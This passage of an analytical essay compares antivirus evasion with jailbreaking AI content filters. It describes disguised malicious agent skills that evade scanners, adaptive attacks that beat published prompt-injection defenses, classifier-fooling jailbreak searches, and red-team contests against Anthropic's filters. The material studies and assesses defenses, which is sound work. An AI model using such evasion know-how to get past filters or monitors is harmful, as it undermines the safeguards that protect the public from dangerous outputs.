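Malware researchers also tried to detect meaning, with tools that looked for a described behaviour and ignored the details of the code. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) tested one of these tools and four commercial scanners on three well-known worms. All five detectors recognised the original worms. After the team disguised the code and checked that the worms still worked, two of the scanners missed all three worms and the other two missed one each. The behaviour-based tool, which looked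 for programs that copy their own file to another location, also missed all three.

The tool failed because it tried to predict what the programs would do by reading their code. One version of the disguise hid values behind satisfiability problems, the kind of logic problem Spinellis used in his proof. A tool that only reads the code may have to solve a very hard problem to find out what it does, but when the program runs, the processor calculates the values directly. Moser and colleagues therefore recommended that defenders run suspicious code as well as read it. Three worms are a small sample, but they show that a detector can look for the right behaviour and still miss it.

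The same thing has since happened with add-ons for AI agents. Public marketplaces offer skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give AI coding agents new abilities. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised 1,613 malicious skills without breaking their attacks. Their stronger method got more than 90% of the skills past each of eight scanners. They also built an auditor that runs a skill in a sandbox and tracks what happens to sensitive data. In a test on real malicious skills, the best scanner that only reads files detected 99% before disguise and 10% after, while the auditor's detection rate stayed at about 87%.

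Those disguises were designed to beat scanners that read files, so attackers who targeted the auditor might do better. Like an antivirus emulator, the auditor depends on a test run, and attackers could try to write a malicious skill that recognises it.

### Reading the answer

A user can reword a harmful request, translate it or put it into a code. An input classifier then has to recognize the disguised request, and it may be worse at this than the main model. In tests by Ball and colleagues, for example, Llama Guard 2 missed far more prompts when they were encoded. But the attack succeeds only if the main model can interpret the request and write something the user can use. Checking the answer therefore resembles generic decryption, because the filter examines the output after the main model has undone the disguise.

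Filtering a model's output is in some ways easier than emulating a program. A filter needs no separate test run, because it can check the real answer as the model writes it and stop it before the user has all of it. This means an attack can't pass by being harmless only during a test. There is also no need to guess how long to wait, because the filter can keep reading until the model stops writing.

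In other ways, the language model filter's job is harder. Malware has to decrypt itself on the computer that the antivirus product is protecting, but a language model can give an encoded answer that the user decodes at home, where no filter can check it. Glukhov and colleagues based their proof on this problem. Even when the answer is readable, the filter still has to judge what it means, whereas an antivirus scanner can compare a virus body exposed by an emulator with a stored signature.

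In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested filters on both requests and answers. They collected 417 harmful prompts from existing datasets and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a question about the history of bomb technology. They then tried ten published jailbreak methods on seven models and measured how many attempts each of six filters caught. One filter could read only requests.

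Two of the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o show that detection depends heavily on which text a filter checks. One encodes the request, and the other starts with innocent questions and works towards the harmful one over several turns. The table gives the share of the 417 attempts that each of three filters flagged.

| Filter | Encoded: request | Encoded: answer | Gradual: request | Gradual: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
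| OpenAI's moderation filter | 10% | 59% | 76% | 10% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 85% | 95% | 11% |
| o3, a general reasoning model | 97% | 95% | 98% | 39% |

The comparison with emulation works well for encoded requests. The two dedicated filters missed most of the requests but caught most of the answers. The reasoning model o3 could already decode the requests, so checking the answers added little.

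The gradual attack had the opposite result. GPT-4o often refused or gave a harmless reply, so a filter shouldn't flag every answer. But a separate model used as a judge rated 43% of these attacks successful, while the two dedicated filters flagged only 10% and 11% of the answers. If the judge was right, each filter missed more than 70% of the successful attacks. The answers may have looked less harmful without the conversation that led to them. Cunningham and colleagues found the same weakness when they checked answers in isolation.

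Xin and colleagues emphasise that at least one of the six filters could detect nearly every attack. But one of the six, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless twin, which makes the result less impressive.

The results for o3 are better evidence. In attacks on the two GPT-4 models, o3 let through no more than 6% of attempts for any attack. It also flagged 14% of the harmless twins, and it took about seven seconds and cost about a cent per sample. Llama Guard flagged 6% of the twins and took a few hundredths of a second, but it let through as many as 48% of attempts for one attack on GPT-4o. The twins are designed to resemble harmful requests, so the false positive rates on ordinary traffic would probably be much lower.

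The test was also static, because nobody revised the attacks when a filter blocked them. Most were designed to overcome a model's trained refusal. Xin and colleagues acknowledge this, and they argue that earlier studies overestimated how well jailbreaks work by testing models without filters. That seems right, but their own test probably overestimates how well the filters work, much like testing a virus scanner on malware whose writers had never seen a scanner. The target models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

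### What a disguise costs the attacker

A careful malware author can usually disguise an attack without making it less effective. Nachenberg points out that a virus that changed its own code at random would usually crash the program it infected, so virus writers built mutation engines that preserve the code's function.

Moser and colleagues measured how their disguise affected ordinary software. Of 774 disguised Linux programs, 11 crashed. The code grew by 237% on average, and processor-heavy programs took about 50% longer to run. A malware author can tolerate these effects, especially since the program runs on someone else's computer. Ji and colleagues found no statistically detectable loss of function in disguised skills run in either OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code.

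Jailbreaks seemed to be different, because a model that has to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate role has less capacity left for answering the question. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". Estimates from 2025 ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack. If the loss were reliably large, developers could worry less about jailbreaks, because a successful attacker would in effect be using a much weaker model.

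In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this holds for stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, using harmless multiple-choice questions about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on all five benchmarks than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

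Ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used, explain much of the difference. Weaker models often failed to decode the question, so they could not answer it. Stronger models could decode it and still had enough capacity left to reason about the answer. As models improve, disguising an attack should therefore weaken it less, bringing the loss closer to that in malware, where it is almost zero.

Jailbreaks still make models less capable at some kinds of work. Averaged over all the models, they lowered scores by 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In an early test on an agentic task, the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell by 40%. Someone trying to build a weapon would probably need long chains of reasoning more than isolated facts, so multiple-choice questions may understate the loss. Zhu and colleagues tested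 only Claude models and assumed that results for harmless biology carry over to harmful biology. They still advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, which is sensible given how quickly the loss has shrunk.

### Whether reading the answer defeats disguise

The history of generic decryption suggests a testable prediction. A jailbreak that only disguises the request should stop working once the filter also reads the answer, because the answer has to be usable. To get past such a filter, attackers would probably have to disguise the answer too and accept a less useful one.

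Zhu and colleagues came close to testing this prediction. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts on three models, then gave each full exchange to Anthropic's current classifier. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past it, as predicted. Some complex ciphers got through in 52% to 92% of cases, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. That also fits the prediction fairly well, since these attackers evaded the classifier but got worse answers.

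The strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, automatically searches for text that the classifier misclassifies. It got through in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the added text misleads the classifier while the main model ignores it and answers the question normally. Antivirus software has no equivalent weakness once an emulator has exposed the body of a virus, because the signature then matches regardless of what else is in the file. An exchange classifier takes the attacker's text as input along with the answer, so that text can affect its result. A classifier that checked only the answer would avoid this, but it would again miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question.

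In the May 2026 tests, the prediction held for most disguises but failed against the best attack. The 28 jailbreaks were also an easier test than new disguises would be, because many came from Anthropic's own bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, so the company had already had a chance to strengthen its classifier against them.

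## Testing an attack against the detector before using it

An attacker with access to the detector can test disguised programs or requests on it first and send only the ones that get through.

Suppose a scanner recognises 99% of the variants that a mutation engine can produce. If a virus author sends out variants at random, the scanner will catch 99 of every 100. But an author who owns a copy of the scanner can test variants at home until one passes, which takes 100 scans on average, and then send that one to every victim. The same scanner will detect none of the copies that victims receive until the vendor issues an update.

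### A market in private scanning

Malware authors rarely know which antivirus product each victim uses, so testing against one product is not enough. Legitimate multi-engine services such as VirusTotal run an uploaded file through many products at once, but they share files with security companies, so an author who tested there would give vendors a sample before the attack began. Counter-antivirus services sold the same check and promised to keep the file private.

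The best documented of these services is Scan4You, which ran from 2009 to 2017. The antivirus company Trend Micro tracked it for five years. According to its report *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, customers could check a file against more than 35 products for 15 cents, or buy 100,000 scans a month for $30. Prices in this market were falling. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus* puts the fee for a package of daily checks at $50 in 2011 and $20 in 2014.

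In 2018 a US court sentenced Ruslans Bondars, who designed and ran Scan4You, to 14 years in prison. The US Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes how some customers used the service. One tested malware that was later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from a retailer, which spent roughly $292 million responding to the intrusion. Another used Scan4You while developing Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers. Citadel had a built-in connection to Scan4You, so its users could test their files without visiting the website.

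The court found a total loss of $20.5 billion. Some of these attacks might have succeeded without testing, so the figure does not measure how much loss the service added. Bondars argued that the product had legal uses and that he was not responsible for the illegal ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker linked to Target data breach gets 14 years in prison* (2018). The Justice Department replied, in effect, that legitimate scanners share their samples and tell users so, while Scan4You promised not to share them.

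Running Scan4You was tedious and not very profitable. Trend Micro estimates that it earned about $15,000 a month in 2013. The operators had to maintain about 40 antivirus products on virtual machines and stop each one from reporting back to its maker. Scan4You usually blocked reports about files, but it also let customers check whether Trend Micro had blacklisted a web address, and those checks went to Trend Micro's own servers. Customers tended to check an address just before starting a campaign. Trend Micro says in *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* that it could often block new malicious domains before the attackers had used them.

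After the arrests in May 2017, Trend Micro expected Scan4You's customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the main rival it knew of. VirusCheckMate's traffic barely changed, and Trend Micro concluded that most of the customers had stopped using public services. That conclusion may be too optimistic, because Trend Micro could see only the address checks that reached its servers, and experienced gangs sometimes ran private scanners.

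The trade continued. On 27 May 2025, US authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish police, seized the domain of another service, AVCheck, and three domains that sold "crypting", the disguising of malware so that antivirus programs miss it. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes AVCheck as one of the largest services of its kind in the world. Criminals had used the seized sites for more than a decade, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, so the sites probably opened before Scan4You closed. The FBI linked one of the crypting sites to the ransomware group Ryuk and to at least 37 other investigations. Investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites sold, according to the US Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. The Dutch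 police put up a fake AVCheck login page to warn and deter its users.

### One method against a learned detector

Evading a signature usually helps an attacker with only one program or family, because the signature covers nothing else. A machine-learning model applies the same learned weights to every file, so a single blind spot may help an attacker get many different programs past it.

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed how broad such a blind spot could be. They studied CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied heavily on a neural network, and found one way to alter malware, without rewriting it, that made the network classify it as harmless. The alteration worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware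 with 'simple' bypass*. The analysis, the method and the blog post took about a week in total.

Ashkenazy and Zini called this a universal bypass. They published it without warning the vendor because they did not regard it as an ordinary software vulnerability. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied three days later that the bypass was not universal and got past only one component of the product, and only in certain circumstances. BlackBerry had already fixed the scoring on its own servers and promised an update for customers' computers within days. It had added checks for tampering, strengthened the model against features that carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate.

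In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for software vulnerabilities, gives the bypass's success rate as about 85% as reported and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. CERT judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. It expected the patch to stop the published version and make similar bypasses harder to find, but thought the remaining features were almost certainly enough for an attacker to exploit.

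The dispute over the word "universal" arose partly because Skylight's percentages describe the file classifier, while BlackBerry was defending a product that also monitored memory and scripts. The classifier is the more relevant comparison for content filters, because filters built from language models are learned classifiers too. A universal jailbreak is the same kind of failure as the Cylance bypass, since one technique works on most of the questions in a domain. The Cylance case therefore predicts that testing will sometimes uncover a broad weakness in a filter, whereas testing against signatures would have yielded only one more undetected file.

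Access to the product mattered too. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that they had also tried to get a CrowdStrike product, but it was technically harder to obtain, whereas Cylance's was easy to download.

### How repeated tries add up

Attackers who have not found a broad weakness can simply keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

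1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1%, this gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, as mentioned earlier, and 95% in 300. If the provider closes the account after five tries, the chance falls to 4.9%, even though the filter itself is no better. An attacker with 60 accounts is back to 300 tries, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the provider checks who can open an account.

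The formula assumes that tries are independent. If they aren't, it can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same request, sending that request 300 times amounts to one try. Attackers may also differ from one another. Suppose half have a technique that works 2% of the time and half have one that never works. The average chance per try is still 1%, but after 300 tries only about 50% of the attackers will have succeeded, instead of the 95% given by the formula.

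An attacker who learns from failed attempts is more likely to succeed eventually. Suppose the first try has a 1% chance of success and each failure raises the chance of the next by a tenth of a percentage point. The attacker then has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries, compared with about 40% if the chance stays at 1%. How fast an attacker learns depends on what the detector reveals. With a confidence score, the attacker can tell whether a blocked revision came closer to passing, which a bare refusal doesn't show.

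### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers let attackers learn from earlier attempts, and chose for each defense the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used automated search and others used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises writing attacks and gets a reward when one succeeds. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the 12 defenses.

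Defenses often let through far more adaptive attacks than fixed ones. One defense, which trained a model to resist injected instructions, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% under an adaptive search. For two others, which made the user's real task more prominent in the prompt, the share of attacks that got through rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%.

Four of the defenses were filters: three small open classifiers and Google's commercial product Model Armor. The search received each filter's verdict and confidence score after every try. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor and two of the open classifiers, and 71% of the time against the third, PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office text, so the filters could not have caught them without blocking many more harmless inputs.

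Nasr and colleagues also held a contest for human attackers, which drew more than 500 participants. In a subset of cases that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. Even if each of 500 people had only an independent 1% chance of breaking a defense, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. The contest therefore shows that a large crowd, which is what a public product faces, will find a way through, but it provides little evidence of how hard the task is for one person.

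Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could withstand attack at all, not how hard it was to break. Their results are strong evidence that the near-zero attack success rates in the original papers were misleading. They are weaker evidence about the filters that large developers build for their most dangerous subjects, because the 12 defenses tested included none of those filters.

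### Two generations of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's studies of its own filters recorded how hard people worked to break them. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude with filters on both requests and answers, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that got the model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as one from a model without safeguards.

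Anthropic's best estimate of the total effort was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so it describes the test as more than 3,000 hours. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, no report had more than five. One report had seemed to show a complete success, but only because a flaw in the surrounding software let text through for a while after the filter had flagged it.

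The system in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. Anthropic then trained a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In an automated test with unfamiliar jailbreaks, the protected model refused more than 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without the filters. But this version had passed only that static test. The contestants had spent their 3,000 hours attacking the earlier system, so their results show only how well the stricter filter resisted attack.

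Cunningham and colleagues closed that gap a year later by having people attack four successive designs at usable settings. They counted a break as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the usual detail. The table shows how much computation each design used relative to the first.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
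|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red teamers, who attack a system to test it, spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The only high-risk break took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a technique that got the system to answer all eight questions. Four techniques had done this against the first design, after an average of 27 hours, and one had done it against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. No paid contestant got all eight answers from the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

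The evidence that the final system uses less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. Testers found one high-risk break in 198,000 attempts. If the final system were as easy to break as the first design, they would have expected 3.7, but would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. If it were as easy to break as the exchange classifier, they would have expected about 1.8, so finding one is no evidence of improvement over that classifier. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which exaggerates how much information they provide, since a red teamer may spend hundreds of attempts revising a single idea.

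Even so, the measured rates are far below the 1% in the earlier example. At 0.005 breaks per 1,000 attempts, an attacker would have about a 0.15% chance of succeeding within 300 tries, and would need around 137,000 tries for an even chance. The participants also had more help than a real attacker would. In the first contest, Anthropic told them which answers had passed the threshold and let them resubmit. But a hostile government could spend far more than the prize money.

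### The UK institute's hours

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models before and after release. Its red team has attacked most of the major developers' systems, measures its effort in hours, and had broken every model it had tried by the time of *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers. The talk compares two models released six months apart. The team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second.

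The institute repeated both findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) gives the increase as roughly 40-fold. This is probably the same comparison, since seven hours is about 40 times 10 minutes.

The 40-fold figure compares two somewhat different tasks. The team broke the first model in 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, while the seven hours are closer to the time needed to find a new attack. Once somebody has found a jailbreak, the next person who learns of it may again need only minutes, until the developer fixes the filter. The comparison also covers only two models, and the attackers were improving over the same period.

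The effort also varies greatly within a single model. Davies reported that one system took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes the progress mainly to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers, because models that score higher on general capability tests are only slightly harder to jailbreak. If he is right, a developer that stops investing in these defenses should not expect greater capability alone to make its models much harder to jailbreak.

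More recent results do not show a further jump. In 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours of testing, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response*. That time is of the same order of magnitude as the best figure from 2025, although the subjects and the attackers' tools may have differed.

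### Whether the price of a break matters

This record could mean that every filter can be broken. Adaptive attackers beat the 12 published defenses, the UK institute has broken every model it tested, and Anthropic's contests produced breaks in each of the four later designs. It could also mean that the best filters are getting harder to break, since the time needed rose from minutes to hours at the institute and the number of high-risk breaks fell from 13 to one at Anthropic. The difficulty also varies by model. FAR.AI's estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) of what an attack costs differ more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

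Both readings fit the facts, and the disagreement is over what a filter should achieve. Nasr and colleagues take their standard from cryptography. They would not call a defense secure in the strong sense if a cluster of ordinary processors could break it in a day, even if few attackers have a cluster. Antivirus software has never met that standard. Its vendors were trying to make attacks cost more than they were worth, and whether they succeeded depends on the attacker. The person who stole 40 million card numbers could test malware for 15 cents a scan, so evading detection was a trivial part of the budget.

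If getting past a content filter takes several hours of expert work, that is a serious obstacle to someone who is curious or angry but unskilled. It would hardly delay a state weapons programme, which has its own experts. Developers worry most about the people in between, and judging how well a filter stops them requires knowing how many people can reuse a jailbreak as well as how long it took to find. When a jailbreak that took seven hours to find stays secret, each new attacker has to do the same seven hours of work. If someone sells it to a hundred customers before the developer notices, those seven hours come to about four minutes per customer.

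The view that filters are becoming harder to break better describes the strongest filters on the few subjects they were built to guard, but it fits other cases poorly. Breaking the filters on most harmful subjects takes ten minutes, which is close to no protection against a practised attacker, and the small open classifiers that many companies can afford did badly against adaptive search. The evidence that difficulty keeps rising is also thin, since it rests largely on two models at the UK institute and a single break at Anthropic.

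### What a hosted filter keeps from the attacker

Scan4You's customers could test as often as they liked because the antivirus products ran on machines that the vendors did not control. At Scan4You's monthly rate, the 198,000 attempts in Anthropic's last contest would have cost about $60. On a hosted model, each of those attempts would leave a record that helps the provider find accounts to close.

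Trend Micro's experience suggests that records of attackers' tests are valuable. The company could block some attacks before they started, even though it saw only part of what Scan4You's customers were testing, and only because of how the operators had set up their service. A model provider sees every request by design. It can study failed attempts, which antivirus vendors almost never got to see, and use them to improve the filter before anyone succeeds. But suspicious requests are a tiny share of the traffic, and logging them helps only if someone examines the logs.

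Hosting also prevents attackers from inspecting the filter itself. Ashkenazy and Zini could reverse-engineer CylancePROTECT on their own computers and see what its network relied on, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do that with their classifiers. An attacker could practise on a similar filter and hope the results carry over, but this should work less well against a probe, which reads the activations of a model the attacker does not have. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, so an attack prepared on one kind may fail against the other.

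These protections slow attackers but don't always stop them. The UK AI Security Institute reports that an automated search found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's hosted classifiers even though the only feedback it received was whether each request was blocked. Providers can also weaken these protections by returning more information than that. Customers can use a confidence score to choose a threshold, but attackers can use it to measure their progress. A field showing whether a classifier or the main model refused a request is useful to honest testers, but attackers can also use it to decide which of the two to work on next.

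Filters that anyone can download have none of these advantages. A company that protects its service with an open classifier such as PromptGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard can log the requests it receives, but an attacker can test prompts on their own copy of the classifier as many times as necessary before sending the company any requests.

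## Updates, response time and false alarms

An attacker can test a program or prompt until it gets past the detector, but that advantage lasts only until the defender changes the detector. Antivirus companies spent decades shortening the time this takes, and they learned that a hurried update can do more damage than the malware it targets.

### From floppy disks to cloud lookups

To update its product, an antivirus vendor collects suspicious files from customers, other vendors and decoy machines, and its analysts and automated systems work out which are malicious. They write a signature for each new threat and test it on a large collection of clean files, because a byte sequence that also occurs in a popular word processor would cause a false alarm on every computer with that program. If the signature matches none of the clean files, the vendor ships it to customers.

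Around 1990, antivirus vendors often delivered updates by posting a floppy disk once a month or once a quarter. This was tolerable while viruses also travelled on floppy disks. Once malware spread by email, vendors moved to internet downloads, at first weekly, then daily, then even more often. Later they kept much of the signature database on their own servers. A customer's computer sends a short fingerprint of an unfamiliar file, and the server looks it up. Because the vendor can change the database at any moment, a new signature protects every connected customer almost as soon as it exists.

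In *CloudAV*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) made an early case for this design. They put a small program on computers at the University of Michigan that sent each new executable file to a central service running ten antivirus products and two behaviour analysers. In a sample of 50 machines, users launched programs an average of 20,500 times a day, but used only 217 different ones. The service could therefore answer nearly every query from its records. An engine needed about 1.3 seconds to analyse a file it had not seen before.

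The service also kept a copy of each file and a record of which machines had run it. When a vendor released a new signature, the service could rescan the copies and list the machines that had already run the malware. Ordinary antivirus products of the time could not do this, and some malware disabled them before the signature arrived.

Developers of hosted language models have had the equivalent of cloud lookups from the start. The filter runs on their servers, so they can update it for everyone at once. If they have kept past conversations, they can also search them for a newly discovered jailbreak. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 partly to allow such searches, and acknowledges that the policy loses it goodwill with customers.

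### How long attacks went undetected

Oberheide and colleagues also measured how far antivirus updates lagged behind malware. They checked 7,220 samples from the year to November 2007 against a weekly archive of McAfee's signature files. McAfee's updates eventually covered 5,147 of the samples, on average about 48 days after the first sighting. The other 2,073 were still undetected when the period ended. The average excludes these samples, some of which had only just appeared, so the true delay was probably longer.

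A detector's score therefore depended on the age of the malware in the test. With up-to-date signatures, the average single product detected 82% of the whole year's samples but only 52% of those from the last day. Ten products together detected 98% of the year's samples and 88% of those from the last day. However, each additional product adds its own false alarms. During the trial, several engines flagged PsExec, a legitimate remote administration tool, and the researchers had to check the records to establish that a known administrator was using it.

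Attacks on unknown software flaws lasted much longer. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) studied zero-day attacks, which they defined as attacks that exploit a flaw before its public disclosure. They started with malicious files that Symantec had linked to known flaws, then searched the download histories of 11 million computers for earlier appearances of the same files. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which had not previously been identified as zero-days. The attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and averaged 312 days.

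The 312-day figure measures how long attackers kept a secret, so it is not comparable with McAfee's 48 days. The 312-day figure is probably too low, because the download records began only in 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier. The method also missed most polymorphic attacks, in which the early files differed from the ones Symantec later identified.

Fifteen of the 18 secret attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of attacks using a given flaw rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Defenders have few chances to notice a technique that an attacker uses sparingly, and a faster update process doesn't help until someone notices it.

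The same should be true of jailbreaks. A developer can probably respond within days to one that appears on social media. Someone who finds a jailbreak privately, uses it for one weapons project and tells nobody might keep it for months. The strictest filters exist to stop this kind of user. If such a jailbreak went unnoticed for even the 48 days in the McAfee data, the records of its first uses could already be gone, because Anthropic keeps them for 30 days.

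### Learning a jailbreak from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a filter could learn from a few successful attacks. They proposed that developers stop looking for a filter that withstands everything and instead watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly. Their best method worked as follows:

1. Take one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies.
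2. Have a language model write up to 1,000 similar attacks for each strategy, aimed at different harmful subjects.
3. Train the input classifier on these attacks together with harmless requests.
4. Set the threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

Averaged over three target models, training the classifier on the full set of generated attacks cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of modified versions, which the classifier had not seen, by 93.6%, so about one in 16 of the modified attacks that would have worked before still did. Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. When the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12% of all attacks, familiar and modified, succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set.

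Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to block the attacks, similar to antivirus signatures. Patterns written from one example of each strategy reduced the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they did much worse than the retrained classifier on modified attacks. Antivirus signatures also work well against known malware and poorly against modified versions.

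The results are now mainly of historical interest because the target models date from 2023 and 2024. The test was also static, with modifications chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the fact, the step that took so long in the zero-day data. They acknowledge that a quick response is not enough on its own if a single harmful answer can do great damage. It works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer may have time to intervene.

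Swanda, Chang and colleagues at Cisco describe a commercial system built on the same idea in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (September 2025). They compare their guardrails directly with malware protection and borrow its tools. Each night, software collects research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports from the previous 24 hours and scores the attacks they describe by likely use, source credibility and ease of execution. Analysts review the high-scoring attacks and, when one has a recognisable form, write a signature for it in YARA, a pattern language that malware researchers developed.

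Before release, Cisco scans every prompt in its database with the new signatures and looks for unexpected blocks. It then tests the signatures in a staging environment and introduces them to customers gradually. Signatures are a stopgap while engineers retrain the machine-learning models. Releasing a retrained model takes days to weeks because retraining can change the verdict on any prompt. The new model first runs in "shadow mode", classifying real traffic without blocking any of it. The old version stays in place, so Cisco can switch customers back at once.

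Swanda and colleagues describe how the system works but don't report its detection rate or how quickly it has responded to particular attacks. Their design shows that when the filter runs on the vendor's servers, delivering a fix takes almost no time, but noticing the attack and checking the fix against harmless traffic still cause delays. The nightly search finds mainly published attacks, so it would not help much against a private jailbreak.

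### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government became involved in an update to a content filter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. In the previous month it had doubled the staff working on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Testers inside and outside the company, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

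Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on a Thursday night about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that White House officials then asked the National Security Agency to help review the finding, and that the agency replied that it was possible to strip away Fable's guardrails.

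The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, three days after Fable's public release.

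#### The government's reasons

Officials gave reasons about both the model and the company. According to Fortune (2026), they said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One told Axios that Mythos had set a new bar, and that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because they fell below it.

Officials also said that Anthropic had not taken them seriously. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Several sources told Fox that the government had warned Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of a new executive order on AI safeguards. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by the privacy association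 IAPP. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. A source close to the company told Fox that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported concern that China might have gained access to Mythos. If that concern was an important reason for the order, repairing Fable's filter could not have addressed it.

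#### Anthropic's account and the safety margin

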